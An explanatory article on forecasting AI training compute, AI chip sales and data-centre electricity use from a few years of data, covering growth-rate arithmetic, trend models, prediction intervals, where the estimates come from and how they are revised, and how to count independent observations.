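# Forecasting AI computing power and electricity use from a few years of annual data

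## The three quantities and the few years of data behind them

Forecasts of AI computing power and electricity use usually project training compute (the computation used to train AI models), the production of specialised AI chips, or the electricity use of the data centres that house those chips. Most extend the growth of the last few years into the future. All three quantities have grown quickly, but at very different rates.

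*Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models (the largest of their day) has grown about 5x a year since 2020. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. Electricity use has grown more slowly. Data centres worldwide used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, 17% more than in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026), though consumption at AI-focused sites rose by 50%.

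### What the quantities measure

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), whereas FLOP per second measures speed. If a developer runs 100,000 chips for 90 days, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, and gets a third of that peak in practice, the run uses about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI has estimated about 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. The figure leaves out the experiments before the final run and all the computation later used to answer users.

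Chips are harder to add up, because a new one may do several times the work of an old one. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of estimated deliveries, converts everything into H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024. It multiplies the number of chips by the ratio of each chip's peak 8-bit operations per second to the H100's. One million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast on paper as an H100, make 2.3 million H100-equivalents. In the second quarter of 2024, by Epoch AI's estimates, Google took delivery of about 375,000 TPU v5e chips and Nvidia sold about 649,000 of its H100 and H200 chips. Google's share of that total is more than a third by number of chips but only a tenth in H100-equivalents. The conversion relies on paper specifications, and real performance can differ from them.

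Electricity forecasts are easy to misread if energy is confused with power. Energy is the total a site uses over a year, given in terawatt-hours (TWh), and power is the rate of use at a given moment, given in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt running all year makes 8.76 TWh, so the 485 TWh that data centres used worldwide in 2025 works out at an average of about 55 GW. TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030*, an account of the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, gives worldwide data-centre capacity as about 120 GW. The dates differ slightly, but most of the gap arises because operators build in spare capacity and servers seldom all run at full load. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) give a central projection for the United States in 2030 of 649 TWh, an average of 74 GW.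 They assume that data centres use about half of the grid connection they ask for, which gives 148 GW of connections. Comparing a forecast in GW with one in TWh requires a utilisation rate like this, and Smith and colleagues note that the current rate is not well documented.

Some quantities are stocks, which exist at a date, such as the chips installed on 31 December, and others are flows, which happen over a period, such as the chips sold in a quarter or the electricity consumed in a year. Training compute fits neither label neatly, since it is a total for one model over one run. Stocks and flows can grow at different rates even when nothing unusual is happening. If a manufacturer starts from nothing and sells 100 units of computing power in its first year, then 250, 625 and 1,563, its sales grow 2.5x a year. The stock goes 100, 350, 975, 2,538, so it grows 3.5x, then 2.8x, then 2.6x, and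 gradually settles towards 2.5x. If sales then stay at 1,563, the stock still rises by 62% the following year. A slump in chip sales can therefore take a long time to affect the electricity figures, because electricity use depends on all the machines that are switched on, old and new.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates the stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in early 2026, which would draw over 10 GW at full power. A finished data centre typically draws about twice as much as its chips alone, so the total would be nearer 20 GW.

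### How short the records are

Epoch AI's chip estimates begin in 2022 for Nvidia, in 2023 for Google (apart from part of a quarter at the end of 2022) and in 2024 for Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Complete calendar-year totals for all five exist only for 2024 and 2025, which gives one year-on-year growth rate. To get around this, Epoch AI uses quarterly data and argues that the missing manufacturers were small, with under 10% of production in early 2024. Quarterly data provides more data points, but ten quarters still cover only two and a half years.

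Starting so late makes sense for estimating today's stock. If sales grow 2.5x a year, the last two years account for 84% of everything ever sold, so ignoring 2019 changes the estimate little. But ignoring 2019 also removes much of the evidence about how steady the growth is.

The electricity series are longer. Smith and colleagues give nine yearly US estimates, for 2016 to 2024, and a tenth for 2025 that is partly projected because their shipment data stop in the third quarter. The worldwide series in the IEA's *Data centre electricity consumption, 2015-2025* (2026) has eleven values. Both series come largely from models, and the Berkeley team has already lowered its estimates for some earlier years. Much of the record also predates the boom that forecasters care about. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so only the values for 2023, 2024 and 2025 are much help in measuring electricity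 demand since then.

Training compute has the most data points of the three quantities, because many models are released each year. Epoch AI has data on individual models from 2010 onwards and finds that training compute grew 4.4x a year over that period. The figure for frontier language models since 2020 is 5x a year. The two rates differ because they cover different models as well as different years. The frontier trend covers six full calendar years and most of a seventh. It is hard to say whether several models from the same year should count as separate pieces of evidence.

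### Growth factors, log growth rates and doubling times

A growth factor is the number by which a quantity is multiplied in a year, so 2.5x means it becomes two and a half times as large. For a change over several years, the annual growth factor is the ratio of the last value to the first, raised to the power of one over the number of years between them.

Growth factors multiply, which makes them easy to average wrongly. A quantity that grows 6x one year and 1.5x the next has grown 9x over two years, or 3x a year, although the simple average of 6 and 1.5 is 3.75. Logarithms remove the problem because they turn multiplication into addition. The log growth rate is the natural logarithm of the growth factor:

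g = ln(G)

A quantity that grows by the same factor every year has a constant g, and its logarithm plotted against time is a straight line. The doubling time follows directly:

doubling time in months = 12 × ln(2) / g

For growth of 2.5x a year, g is 0.916, so the doubling time is 12 × 0.693 / 0.916 = 9.1 months. The table gives doubling times for the headline figures and for an earlier estimate of chip growth, 3.3x a year, which Epoch AI got by fitting a trend to quarterly sales from 2022 onwards. The estimates cover different periods, so comparing them can't show whether chip growth has slowed.

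| Quantity | Growth factor per year | Log growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, frontier language models, since 2020 | 5x | 1.61 | 5.2 months |
| AI chips sold per quarter, fit from 2022 | 3.3x | 1.19 | 7.0 months |
| AI chips sold per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5x | 0.92 | 9.1 months |
| Data-centre electricity worldwide, 2024 to 2025 | 1.17x | 0.16 | 53 months |

Some sources give growth in orders of magnitude (OOM) per year, which is the base-10 logarithm of the annual growth factor, so 5x a year is 0.7 OOM. These conversions also help in checking claims. Epoch AI says that training compute among the top five models has grown by a factor of about 10,000 since 2020. That is 4 OOM, which takes 5.7 years at 5x a year, so the two figures are consistent.

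### Two models of a trend

Forecasting requires both a growth rate and an assumption about what happens after an unusual year. The two simplest models differ in that assumption. In both, y(t) is the logarithm of the quantity in year t.

The fixed-trend model says that yearly values scatter around one unchanging line:

y(t) = a + b·t + error(t)

Here a is the starting level and b is the log growth rate. The error is a random deviation drawn independently each year, so a year above the trend doesn't make the next one more likely to be above it. Epoch AI's 3.3x figure comes from a model of this kind, a straight line fitted to the logarithms of quarterly sales.

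The random walk with drift has no line to return to. Each year starts from wherever the last one ended:

y(t) = y(t−1) + d + shock(t)

The drift d is the average log growth, and the shock stays in the level for good.

Suppose sales are 100 this year and normally grow 2.5x a year, so the forecast is 250 for next year and 625 for the year after. Next year's sales are then 300. Under the fixed trend, the extra 50 is temporary, so the forecast for the following year is still 625. Under the random walk, growth continues from 300, so the forecast is 750. Which forecast is more believable depends on why sales were higher than expected. If a customer brought an order forward by three months, 625 looks right, but if the extra sales came from a new factory, 750 is more believable.

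The models also differ in how quickly uncertainty grows. If the typical error or shock is 0.3 on the log scale, a factor of about 1.35, and the growth rate is known exactly, the fixed-trend forecast is typically off by a factor of 1.35, whether it is for one year ahead or four. In the random walk, shocks accumulate and the typical error grows with the square root of time, reaching 0.6, a factor of 1.8, after four years.

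The best estimate of the drift in a random walk is the last value minus the first, divided by the number of years between them, so the values in between don't affect it, whereas a fitted line uses every point. With ten yearly values or fewer, both models will often fit about equally well, so the choice between them has to rest partly on knowledge of how the industry works.

### Confidence intervals and prediction intervals

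A confidence interval is a range for an estimated quantity, such as the average growth rate. A 90% interval comes from a procedure that would produce a range containing the true value nine times out of ten if the model behind it were right. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 2.7x to 4.1x for the 3.3x estimate, or a doubling time of 6 to 8 months.

A prediction interval is a range for a future value. It is always wider than the confidence interval for average growth because it allows for future shocks as well as error in the estimated growth rate. Suppose five yearly log growth rates average 0.90, or about 2.5x a year, with a standard deviation of 0.30, and the random walk is the right model. The standard error of the average is 0.30/√5, or 0.134. With only five observations, the multiplier for a 90% interval is 2.13, rather than the 1.64 used for large samples. The 90% confidence interval for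 average growth is then 1.8x to 3.3x. For growth next year, the standard deviation of the forecast error is 0.30 × √(1 + 1/5), or 0.33, and the 90% prediction interval is 1.2x to 5.0x.

More years of data would narrow the confidence interval for the growth rate almost to a point, but the range for next year's value would stay wide because next year's shock hasn't happened yet. People who quote the confidence interval as the range for next year's value claim far more precision than they have.

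### Who uses the forecasts

Grid planners perhaps have the most to lose from a wrong forecast. Epoch AI estimates that developers can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years. Power lines and plants usually take longer. The IEA says operators often ask for an oversized connection and then fill the building gradually, so even the peak load of a known project is uncertain. If electricity use grows 10% a year from 485 TWh in 2025, it reaches 781 TWh in 2030, and at 17% a year it reaches 1,063 TWh. The difference is 32 GW of constant load. If planners build for the higher figure and demand only reaches the lower one, somebody has to pay for idle equipment, while the opposite mistake means shortages and queues for connections.

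Some regulators impose duties on models trained with more than a set amount of compute, and they need to know how soon ordinary models will cross that threshold. Epoch AI has built an interactive tool for projecting how many will. An error in the growth rate matters less here. The largest training runs would reach a threshold 100 times above today's largest in 3.3 years if training compute grows 4x a year and in 2.6 years if it grows 6x, the two ends of Epoch AI's 90% interval. That nine-month difference is tolerable because the regulator can revise the rule.

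AI forecasters use the same growth rates to predict what AI systems will be able to do and when. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, starts from Epoch AI's figure of about 20 million AI chips in data centres, doubling every nine months or so, and reaches about 200 million by the end of 2028. If the number of chips grew 3.3x a year instead, it would reach roughly 400 million over the same two and a half years.

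## Checking where each annual figure comes from

Both projections for the end of 2028, 200 million and 400 million chips, start from an estimate of about 20 million chips in data centres in 2026. Epoch AI inferred that number from company accounts, press reports about prices and remarks by executives; nobody has counted the chips. Electricity totals and most of the recent training-compute figures are also model outputs, so a forecaster who draws a trend line through them is fitting one model to the results of another. The line can still be useful, but the forecaster needs to know which numbers are measurements, which are assumptions, and whether the errors are likely to stay the same size from year to year.

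### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia reports its revenue every quarter but seldom reports how many chips it has sold, so Epoch AI estimates chip sales from revenue. It starts with revenue from "compute", the part of the data-centre business that excludes networking equipment. This was $38.9 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2024 and $102.3 billion in the following one. Epoch AI assumes that 95% to 99% of it is hardware and the rest is software and cloud services. It then divides each quarter's revenue among the types of chip on sale, based mostly on what executives tell investors. For example, they said that Blackwell, the generation after the H100, made up nearly 70% of compute revenue in the quarter that ended in April 2025. Epoch AI divides each type's revenue by an estimated price to get a number of chips, then converts Nvidia's fiscal quarters into calendar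 quarters.

The price is probably the least reliable input. Nvidia rarely publishes one, so the estimates come from journalists and analysts. For the H100 and H200, Nvidia's Hopper generation, Epoch AI uses a range of $25,000 to $32,000 in 2024. Revenue of $20 billion then means 800,000 chips at the low price and 625,000 at the high one. For the most common Blackwell version, the range is $33,000 to $42,000, which Epoch AI describes as a "somewhat unprincipled widening" of the $35,000 to $40,000 its evidence supported. Nvidia also sells some chips inside complete servers, and part of that revenue pays for other components.

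Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has provided a rare check on Epoch AI's model. He said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China. The model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million, so its total is 2% lower. The gap in computing power is larger, because the model has fewer Blackwell chips, which are far more powerful than Hoppers. If each Blackwell counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents and each Hopper as one, the model gives 10.7 million H100-equivalents, 7% less than the 11.5 million calculated from Huang's figures.

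For a forecast, it matters more that the two errors run in opposite directions. Nvidia sold most of its Hoppers in 2023 and 2024 and most of its Blackwells in 2025, so the model probably overstates the earlier years and understates the latest one, which makes growth look slower than it was. Epoch AI suggests that it may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper or set the Blackwell price too high, and has not tried to resolve the difference fully. Rounding could explain the Hopper gap but not the Blackwell one, because Huang counted 6 million Blackwell dies, two to a chip, and Epoch AI's figure amounts to about 5 million dies.

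The last step slightly changes the shape of the series. Nvidia's fiscal quarters end in late January, April, July and October, so the calendar quarter from October to December contains one month of one fiscal quarter and two months of the next. Suppose sales are 100 per fiscal quarter until the end of October and then jump to 200. If the forecaster spreads each fiscal quarter evenly over its months, the calendar quarters come to 100, 167 and 200, so a sudden doubling looks like growth over two quarters. Each fiscal quarter also contributes to two calendar quarters, so an error in one fiscal figure affects both. Annual totals change much less, because the conversion only moves months at either end of the year.

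Epoch AI uses different methods for the other manufacturers. Google does not disclose how many of its TPUs it buys, so Epoch AI estimates what Google pays Broadcom, which supplies them, and divides by a price calculated from component costs and Broadcom's likely profit margin. For Amazon it relies mainly on one disclosure by the company, and for Huawei it combines the estimates of outside analysts. The reliability of the industry total therefore depends on each manufacturer's share of it. If Google's share rises, for example, the total depends more on guesses about Broadcom's margin.

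### How electricity estimates are made and revised

Metered data could settle how much electricity data centres use, but few published estimates rely on it. Ireland's measurements show an increase from 1.2 TWh in 2015 to 3.0 TWh in 2020. In *Sources of data center energy estimates*, Mytton and Ashtine reviewed 46 publications from 2007 to 2021 that contained original estimates for a country, a region or the world. Only one worked down from totals reported by governments and companies. The rest either used component models, which start from the number of servers and the power each one draws, or extrapolated from someone else's estimate.

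Some annual figures are extrapolated from earlier ones using an assumed growth rate. Mytton and Ashtine describe a 2013 paper in which Corcoran and Andrae took earlier estimates by the researcher Jonathan Koomey and raised the growth rate from 8% to 12% for 2011 and 2012, because they expected new cloud services to increase use. A forecaster who fits a trend line to a series that includes those two years will partly recover the 12% that Corcoran and Andrae assumed.

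Component models have a different problem because their estimates for past years keep changing. In December 2024, Berkeley Lab published yearly estimates of US data centre electricity use up to 2023 and a range for later years. In the June 2026 update, Smith and colleagues put 2024 at 192 TWh, or 4.7% of US electricity, at the low end of the earlier range, and slightly lowered the figures for previous years. The main reason was that reported 2023 and 2024 shipments of GPUs, the type of AI chip that Nvidia sells, had been revised down. Smith and colleagues also changed their assumptions about the power that AI servers draw when answering users' requests or sitting idle, and neither change came from metering the country's data centres.

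The inputs came from the market data companies Omdia, S&P Global and International Data Corporation (IDC). When one of them revises its count of past shipments, the estimates of past electricity use change too. The latest years are the most exposed to these revisions because that is when the AI chips arrived. Smith and colleagues' partly projected value for 2025 is likely to change again.

A forecaster who adds only the newest value to an old spreadsheet can make growth appear to change when it didn't. Suppose an old release lists 2023 as 100, and a new release lists 2023 as 95 and 2024 as 110. Growth is 16% within the new release, but 10% if the forecaster keeps the old figure for 2023. The whole series should come from one release. Old releases are still worth keeping, because comparing them with the new one gives an idea of how much the most recent values are usually revised.

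### Different totals for the same year

The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) includes data-centre electricity for the first time. It puts US use in 2025 at nearly 313 TWh, according to *Data centers use more power in the US than in any other country* (McCarthy, 2026). *Data centers' global power consumption jumps 17%* (Storrow, 2026) reports a lower estimate of 256 TWh for the same year from the International Data Center Authority, a think tank. The 57 TWh gap is 22% of the lower figure, equivalent to 6.5 GW of constant load, and nearly as large as a year's growth in US use.

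| Source, for 2025 | World (TWh) | United States (TWh) | China (TWh) | World growth on 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Institute | 788 | 313 | 206 | 19.7% |
| International Data Center Authority, from Storrow | not given | 256 | 74 | 17% |
| IEA | 485 | not given | not given | 17% |

The two sets of figures may differ in scope. The Energy Institute's come from S&P Global and cover 47 countries. They include power for cooling, lighting and security, but leave out server rooms, server closets, very small data centres and telecoms hubs. Storrow does not state which sites the International Data Center Authority counts, so the two definitions can't be compared. However, the Energy Institute's total for China is 2.8 times the Authority's, while its US total is only 1.2 times as large, and a single rule about small sites would be unlikely to produce both ratios. It seems more likely that the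 two organisations also disagree about which data centres exist or how hard they run.

The Energy Institute's world total is 62% above the IEA's, even though it covers a limited set of countries and leaves out small sites. The Energy Institute multiplies the power that computing equipment uses by two assumed numbers, one for cooling and other overheads and one for running time, so a 10% error in either changes the total by 10%.

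According to a Motley Fool forum thread opened by DB2 (2026), the Energy Institute's growth rate for the United States in 2025 was 25.5%, which implies about 249 TWh in 2024. That is 30% higher than the 192 TWh that Smith and colleagues at Berkeley Lab give for 2024. Smith and colleagues exclude cryptocurrency mining, while the Energy Institute's notes on scope don't mention it, so this could explain part of the gap.

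Sources agree much better on growth than on levels. World growth in 2025 was 17% in two of the estimates and 19.7% in the third. Over five years, those rates multiply use by 2.2 and 2.5, a difference of 12%, whereas the starting points differ by 62%. Someone forecasting a level in TWh has to choose one organisation's baseline, and should take both past and present figures from that organisation.

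The estimates may share inputs, however, so their agreement on growth is weaker evidence than it looks. S&P Global supplies all of the Energy Institute's series and some of the data that Smith and colleagues use.

### How much the estimates depend on the same sources

Mytton and Ashtine reviewed 46 publications containing 258 estimates and traced the sources behind each component, such as servers, storage or cooling, which gave 676 source entries. Twenty of the publications (43%) cited IDC and 14 (30%) cited the network equipment maker Cisco, with some citing both. Works by Koomey were also cited in 43% of the publications. Much of the data from IDC and Cisco is private, so readers can't repeat calculations that use it.

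Many of the other sources were also hard to check. Mytton and Ashtine found broken web links for 11% of them, and another 10% had citations too vague to locate the document. Only 31% had been peer reviewed. Of the sources with a date, 65% were from 2015 or earlier, which is old for a field where the equipment changes every few years.

Mytton and Ashtine looked only at the sources that each publication cited directly. Two publications that cite different reports may still depend on the same IDC shipment figures one step further back, so the real overlap could be greater. Estimates that all take their server numbers from IDC will agree with one another even if IDC is wrong, and averaging them won't remove the error. It is therefore useful to check where any new estimate got its count of machines.

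The review ends in 2021, before the boom in AI chips, and sources may have improved since. Smith and colleagues describe their methods in some detail and state their main assumptions, but their shipment data still come from the same kind of commercial supplier.

### Estimates of training compute

Figures for training compute can be wrong by far more than 15% or 20%, because many developers no longer publish them. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the compute behind the company's models have typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, and many used considerably less. Anthropic had earlier corrected the writer Ethan Mollick, telling him that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train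 (quoted in Willison, 2025).

An estimate by Vladimir Nesov, who had put some of Anthropic's Opus models at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, shows how such errors arise. He revised it after the statement, in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong. A standard rule of thumb for the main stage of training is:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A model's active parameters are the numbers, adjusted in training, that it uses to process any one token (a fragment of text). Nesov had assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per active parameter, which gives 7.8 × 10^13 tokens and 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP. He now guesses 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens for each, which gives 2.7 × 10^13 tokens and 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP, about a quarter of the earlier FLOP figure.

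Neither change is extreme, but their effects multiply. Compute also grows with the square of the number of parameters, because a larger model is trained on proportionally more tokens, so cutting parameters by 31% cuts compute by 52%. Nesov had inferred the model's size partly from Anthropic's likely profit margin on running it, which required guessing how much of their capacity the chips use in practice. He had assumed 60% to 70% and now thinks 40% may be closer.

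Part of the revision concerns the number format. An H100 can do twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones, so the same weeks on the same chips can yield two different FLOP totals. In *backslashN's Shortform*, Nesov had counted in 8-bit operations and now suspects that Anthropic trained in 16-bit. Totals for different training runs are directly comparable only if they use the same format.

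### What a 15% error does to a growth rate

The Energy Institute's world figures for 2020 to 2025 are 411, 454, 494, 578, 658 and 788 TWh. Fitting a straight line to their logarithms gives growth of 13.8% a year (a slope of 0.129) and a forecast of 1,451 TWh for 2030.

Suppose the 2025 value should be 15% higher, about the gap between Huang's Blackwell count and Epoch AI's, and the other values are correct. The correction adds ln(1.15), or 0.140, to the 2025 logarithm. In a line fitted to six yearly values, the slope changes by one-seventh of any change in the last logarithm, so it rises by 0.020 to 0.149, and growth becomes 16.1% a year. The 2030 forecast rises by 19%, more than the 15% correction, because the line is higher and steeper.

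The effect is larger under a random walk with drift, because the last value helps set the growth rate and is also the starting point of the forecast. A five-year forecast from a five-year history equals the last value squared, divided by the first, so if the last value is 15% too high, the forecast is 32% too high.

| Value used for 2025 (TWh) | Growth, fitted line | 2030 forecast, fitted line (TWh) | Growth, random walk | 2030 forecast, random walk (TWh) |
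|---|---|---|---|---|
| 670 (15% lower) | 11.2% | 1,187 | 10.3% | 1,092 |
| 788 (as published) | 13.8% | 1,451 | 13.9% | 1,511 |
| 906 (15% higher) | 16.1% | 1,725 | 17.1% | 1,998 |

The effect of an error depends heavily on which year it is in. If the value for 2022 were 15% higher instead, the fitted growth rate would fall only from 13.8% to 13.4%, and the random walk would not change. The last value has the most influence and is usually also the least reliable.

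An error in one year can also look like a change of trend. If the 2024 figure were 15% too high, at 757 TWh, growth would appear to be 31% in 2024 and 4% in 2025, instead of the 14% and 20% calculated from the published figures. Before trying to explain a slowdown, it makes sense to check whether the previous year's figure was too high.

### Random error, constant bias and changing bias

A simple way to write the difference between a recorded value and the truth is:

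recorded log = true log + c + k·t + e(t)

Here c is a constant bias, k is the amount by which a bias grows each year, and e(t) is a random error that differs from year to year.

Random errors make the fitted growth rate less precise but don't bias it up or down. If each of the six values had an independent error of about 15%, the fitted rate would typically be off by 3 or 4 percentage points, so a true rate of 13.8% could easily come out as 10% or 18%. With eleven values, the typical error falls to about 1.5 points.

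An error of the same percentage in every year doesn't change the growth rate, because it adds the same constant to every logarithm, which shifts the line without changing its slope. If the Energy Institute's figures were 62% too high in every year, growth would still be 13.8% a year, but the forecast for 2030 would fall from 1,451 to 893 TWh. Leaving out a fixed amount each year does change the growth rate. If the excluded server rooms and closets used a steady 100 TWh a year, the total including them would have grown from 511 to 888 TWh, or 11.7% a year between the first and last values, compared with 13.9% without them.

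A changing bias does the most damage because k adds directly to the estimated slope. Suppose the first value is right and the overstatement grows evenly to 15% over the five years. A true growth rate of 13.8% then appears as 17.0%. The points scatter around the steeper line exactly as they did around the true one, so no statistical test on the series itself can detect the problem, and collecting more years of the same data doesn't help.

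The evidence has to come from outside the series. Disclosures like Huang's are best, but it also helps to compare successive releases and check which assumptions an estimator has kept fixed while the technology changed. For example, if cooling becomes more efficient every year and a model keeps the old overhead, its electricity estimates will rise relative to actual use.

Training compute is especially prone to this problem because developers used to publish more than they do now. OpenAI gave the training compute of GPT-3 in 2020, but outsiders have to estimate it for many recent models. If the early values are right and the latest ones are four times too high, annual growth over six years is overstated by a factor of 4^(1/6), or about 1.26, so true growth of 4x a year would appear to be 5x.

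The true effect on Epoch AI's 5x estimate is probably smaller. Kaplan was writing about most models from one developer, Anthropic, and in *backslashN's Shortform* Nesov still expects its largest models to have used more than 10^26 FLOP. The frontier trend follows the largest models from all developers, so the effect depends on how far the estimates for those few models are wrong.

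## Counting independent observations in training-compute data

Even if every compute estimate were exact, the 5x growth rate would still be uncertain, because it comes from a few dozen models released in less than seven years. Formulas for uncertainty usually depend on the number of observations and assume that they are independent. Two models that one company trains in the same year on the same chips, for example, are not independent, and a forecaster who counts both in full will report a range that is too narrow.

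### Effective sample size

The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as the dependent ones at hand. Take the average of n yearly growth rates, where neighbouring years have a correlation of p. With a positive p, one year of unusually fast growth tends to precede another, perhaps because chip makers are still working through a backlog of orders. If the correlation fades evenly with distance (p² for values two years apart, p³ for three), then:

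effective sample size ≈ n(1 − p)/(1 + p)

With eight years of data and a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 8 × 0.5/1.5, or about 2.7. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so the average is about 1.7 times as uncertain as it would be with eight independent values.

The approximation is rough for such a short series. For eight values, adding up the correlations exactly gives 3.2 independent observations instead of 2.7. At a correlation of 0.8, the exact sum gives 1.7, while the approximation gives 0.9, which can't be right because it is less than one observation.

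Not knowing p is a bigger problem. An estimate of p from eight values is typically off by about 0.3 and tends to be too low. If the true correlation is 0.5, the average estimate is only about 0.2, which would give an effective sample size of 5.3. The values in a short series therefore look more independent than they are. Trying several plausible values of p is safer than relying on the estimate.

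### Years of data and number of readings

Quarterly or monthly figures may help when the record is short, depending on which of the two models of a trend is right.

Under the random walk, with a yearly drift of d, adding up T years of growth gives:

last value − first value = T·d + sum of the shocks

Dividing by T gives the estimated drift:

estimated drift = (last value − first value)/T = d + (sum of the shocks)/T

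If the yearly shocks are independent and have a standard deviation of s, their sum over T years has a standard deviation of s√T, so the standard error of the estimated drift is s/√T. Taking more readings within the same years doesn't reduce it. Quarterly data split each yearly shock into four smaller ones with the same total, so they give exactly the same estimated drift as yearly data.

Quarterly data do give a better estimate of s, the year-to-year noise. The estimate is typically off by about 35% with five yearly growth rates and by about 16% with 20 quarterly ones. The multiplier for a 90% interval allows for this error, so a better estimate of s reduces the multiplier. In the earlier example, with average log growth of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.30, five yearly rates gave a range of 1.8x to 3.3x. If 20 quarterly rates implied the same yearly noise, the multiplier would fall from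 2.13 to 1.73 and the range would be 1.9x to 3.1x. Daily data would narrow it only to 2.0x to 3.1x, because the standard error would still be 0.134. Twenty years of yearly data would give 2.2x to 2.8x.

Quarterly data improve the estimate of s only if the quarterly shocks are independent. Converting Nvidia's fiscal quarters into calendar quarters smooths the series, so a forecaster who scales up the quarterly noise will underestimate the yearly noise.

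Under a fixed trend, more readings improve the slope estimate because their independent errors average out. If n readings are evenly spaced over T years, each with a typical error of e, the standard error of the slope is roughly 3.5e/(T√n). The table compares the two models, using 0.30 for both the error around the fixed trend and the yearly shock in the random walk.

| Data | Readings | Standard error of log growth, fixed trend | Standard error of log growth, random walk |
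|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly for 5 years | 6 | 0.072 | 0.134 |
| Quarterly for 5 years | 21 | 0.043 | 0.134 |
| Monthly for 5 years | 61 | 0.026 | 0.134 |
| Yearly for 10 years | 11 | 0.029 | 0.095 |

Under the fixed trend, five years of monthly readings are about as good as ten years of yearly readings, but only if each month's error is independent of the previous month's. That is hard to believe of chip sales or electricity use. For example, a customer who delays a large order affects the figures for several months.

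The random walk is probably the safer default for technology data. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), a study of how the costs of many technologies fall, argues that a random walk is the best way to add noise to Moore's law (steady exponential improvement). Someone who picks the fixed trend because it gives a smaller error should have a reason to expect the quantity to return to its old trend after a shock.

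### How Epoch AI fits the training-compute trend

Training compute data doesn't come in yearly readings, because developers release models at irregular dates. Epoch AI's database holds more than 3,500 models, most of them far too small to matter for a frontier trend. Epoch AI normally counts a model as frontier if it was among the 10 largest by training compute when it came out, but for the 5x figure it uses the five largest language models. The compute needed to qualify rises as developers release larger models.

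Epoch AI then takes the logarithm of each model's compute and fits a straight line against release date. The slope is the log growth rate. Epoch AI estimates the uncertainty in the slope with the bootstrap, which resamples the data. With 42 models, a computer draws 42 times at random from the list, putting each model back after it is drawn. Some models come up twice or more, and about a third don't come up at all. The computer fits a line to this sample and records the slope. After 500 or 1,000 repetitions, depending on the analysis, the middle 90% of the slopes form the 90% interval.

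The bootstrap doesn't require a formula for the error, but resampling single models treats each one as an independent draw, as if any model could have been larger or smaller without affecting the others.

An ordinary regression makes the same assumption. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) fits a line to 47 frontier models from Epoch AI's data, released between September 2010 and August 2024. The fit gives a doubling time of 5.3 months, with a 95% interval of 5.1 to 5.5 months, equivalent to growth of 4.5x to 5.1x a year. That interval is very narrow for data in which even the most reliable compute estimates can be wrong by a factor of three.

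### Why the models are not independent

Models from one company tend to rise and fall in size together because the company trains them on the same chips. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a 2025 article from the AI news site Transformer, describes how this worked at OpenAI. Each GPT model was about 100 times larger than the one before until GPT-5, which used less compute than GPT-4.5 for pretraining, the main stage of training. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that another hundredfold step would have needed at least 200,000 of them, and probably more, for months. OpenAI also needed chips to answer users' requests and run experiments.

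Companies also depend on the same suppliers. If Nvidia had delivered the H100 a year late, several developers would have trained smaller models in 2023 and 2024, and the whole cluster of points would have been lower. Resampling one model at a time almost never lowers a whole cluster this way, because it mixes models above and below the trend within every generation.

A simple formula gives an idea of how much this could matter. If each year contains m models, and their deviations from the trend have a correlation of r within the same year, then:

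effective number of models = n/(1 + (m − 1)r)

In a 2025 analysis, Epoch AI fitted a trend to 42 language models and found that training compute grew 4.8x a year, with a 90% interval of 4.1x to 5.6x. Spread evenly over six calendar years, that is seven models a year. If the correlation r between models from the same year were 0.5, the effective number of observations would be 42/4, or 10.5. The standard error would double, widening the interval to 3.5x to 6.6x. The 0.5 is an assumption, but it seems more plausible than the zero correlation implied by the bootstrap over single models.

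The rule for choosing frontier models also makes the data points somewhat dependent on one another. A model enters the list only if it used more training compute than the fifth or tenth largest model so far, so small models never appear and the points lie closer to the trend line than a company's full set of releases would. Overestimating the compute of one very large model can also keep another off the list.

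Some compute estimates for the newest models are based on the developer's chip supply. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a blog post about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, quotes a guess by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that the model took about 10^27 FLOP. He based it on Anthropic's overall supply of computing power. The post notes that this roughly matches Epoch AI's trend, but such a guess is weak evidence that the trend has continued, especially since Kaplan has said that outsiders have typically overestimated Anthropic's compute.

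### Resampling companies or years

A cluster bootstrap resamples whole groups of models instead of single models. To resample by company, the computer draws companies at random with replacement and includes every model from each one, so some samples will contain OpenAI twice and Google DeepMind not at all. The resulting range reflects differences in how fast companies scale up, which could be large. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that training compute for the largest models grew 5.3x a year at OpenAI (2.5x to 10.2x), 4.9x at Google DeepMind (3.8x to 6.1x) and 7.1x at Meta (4.8x to 10.1x).

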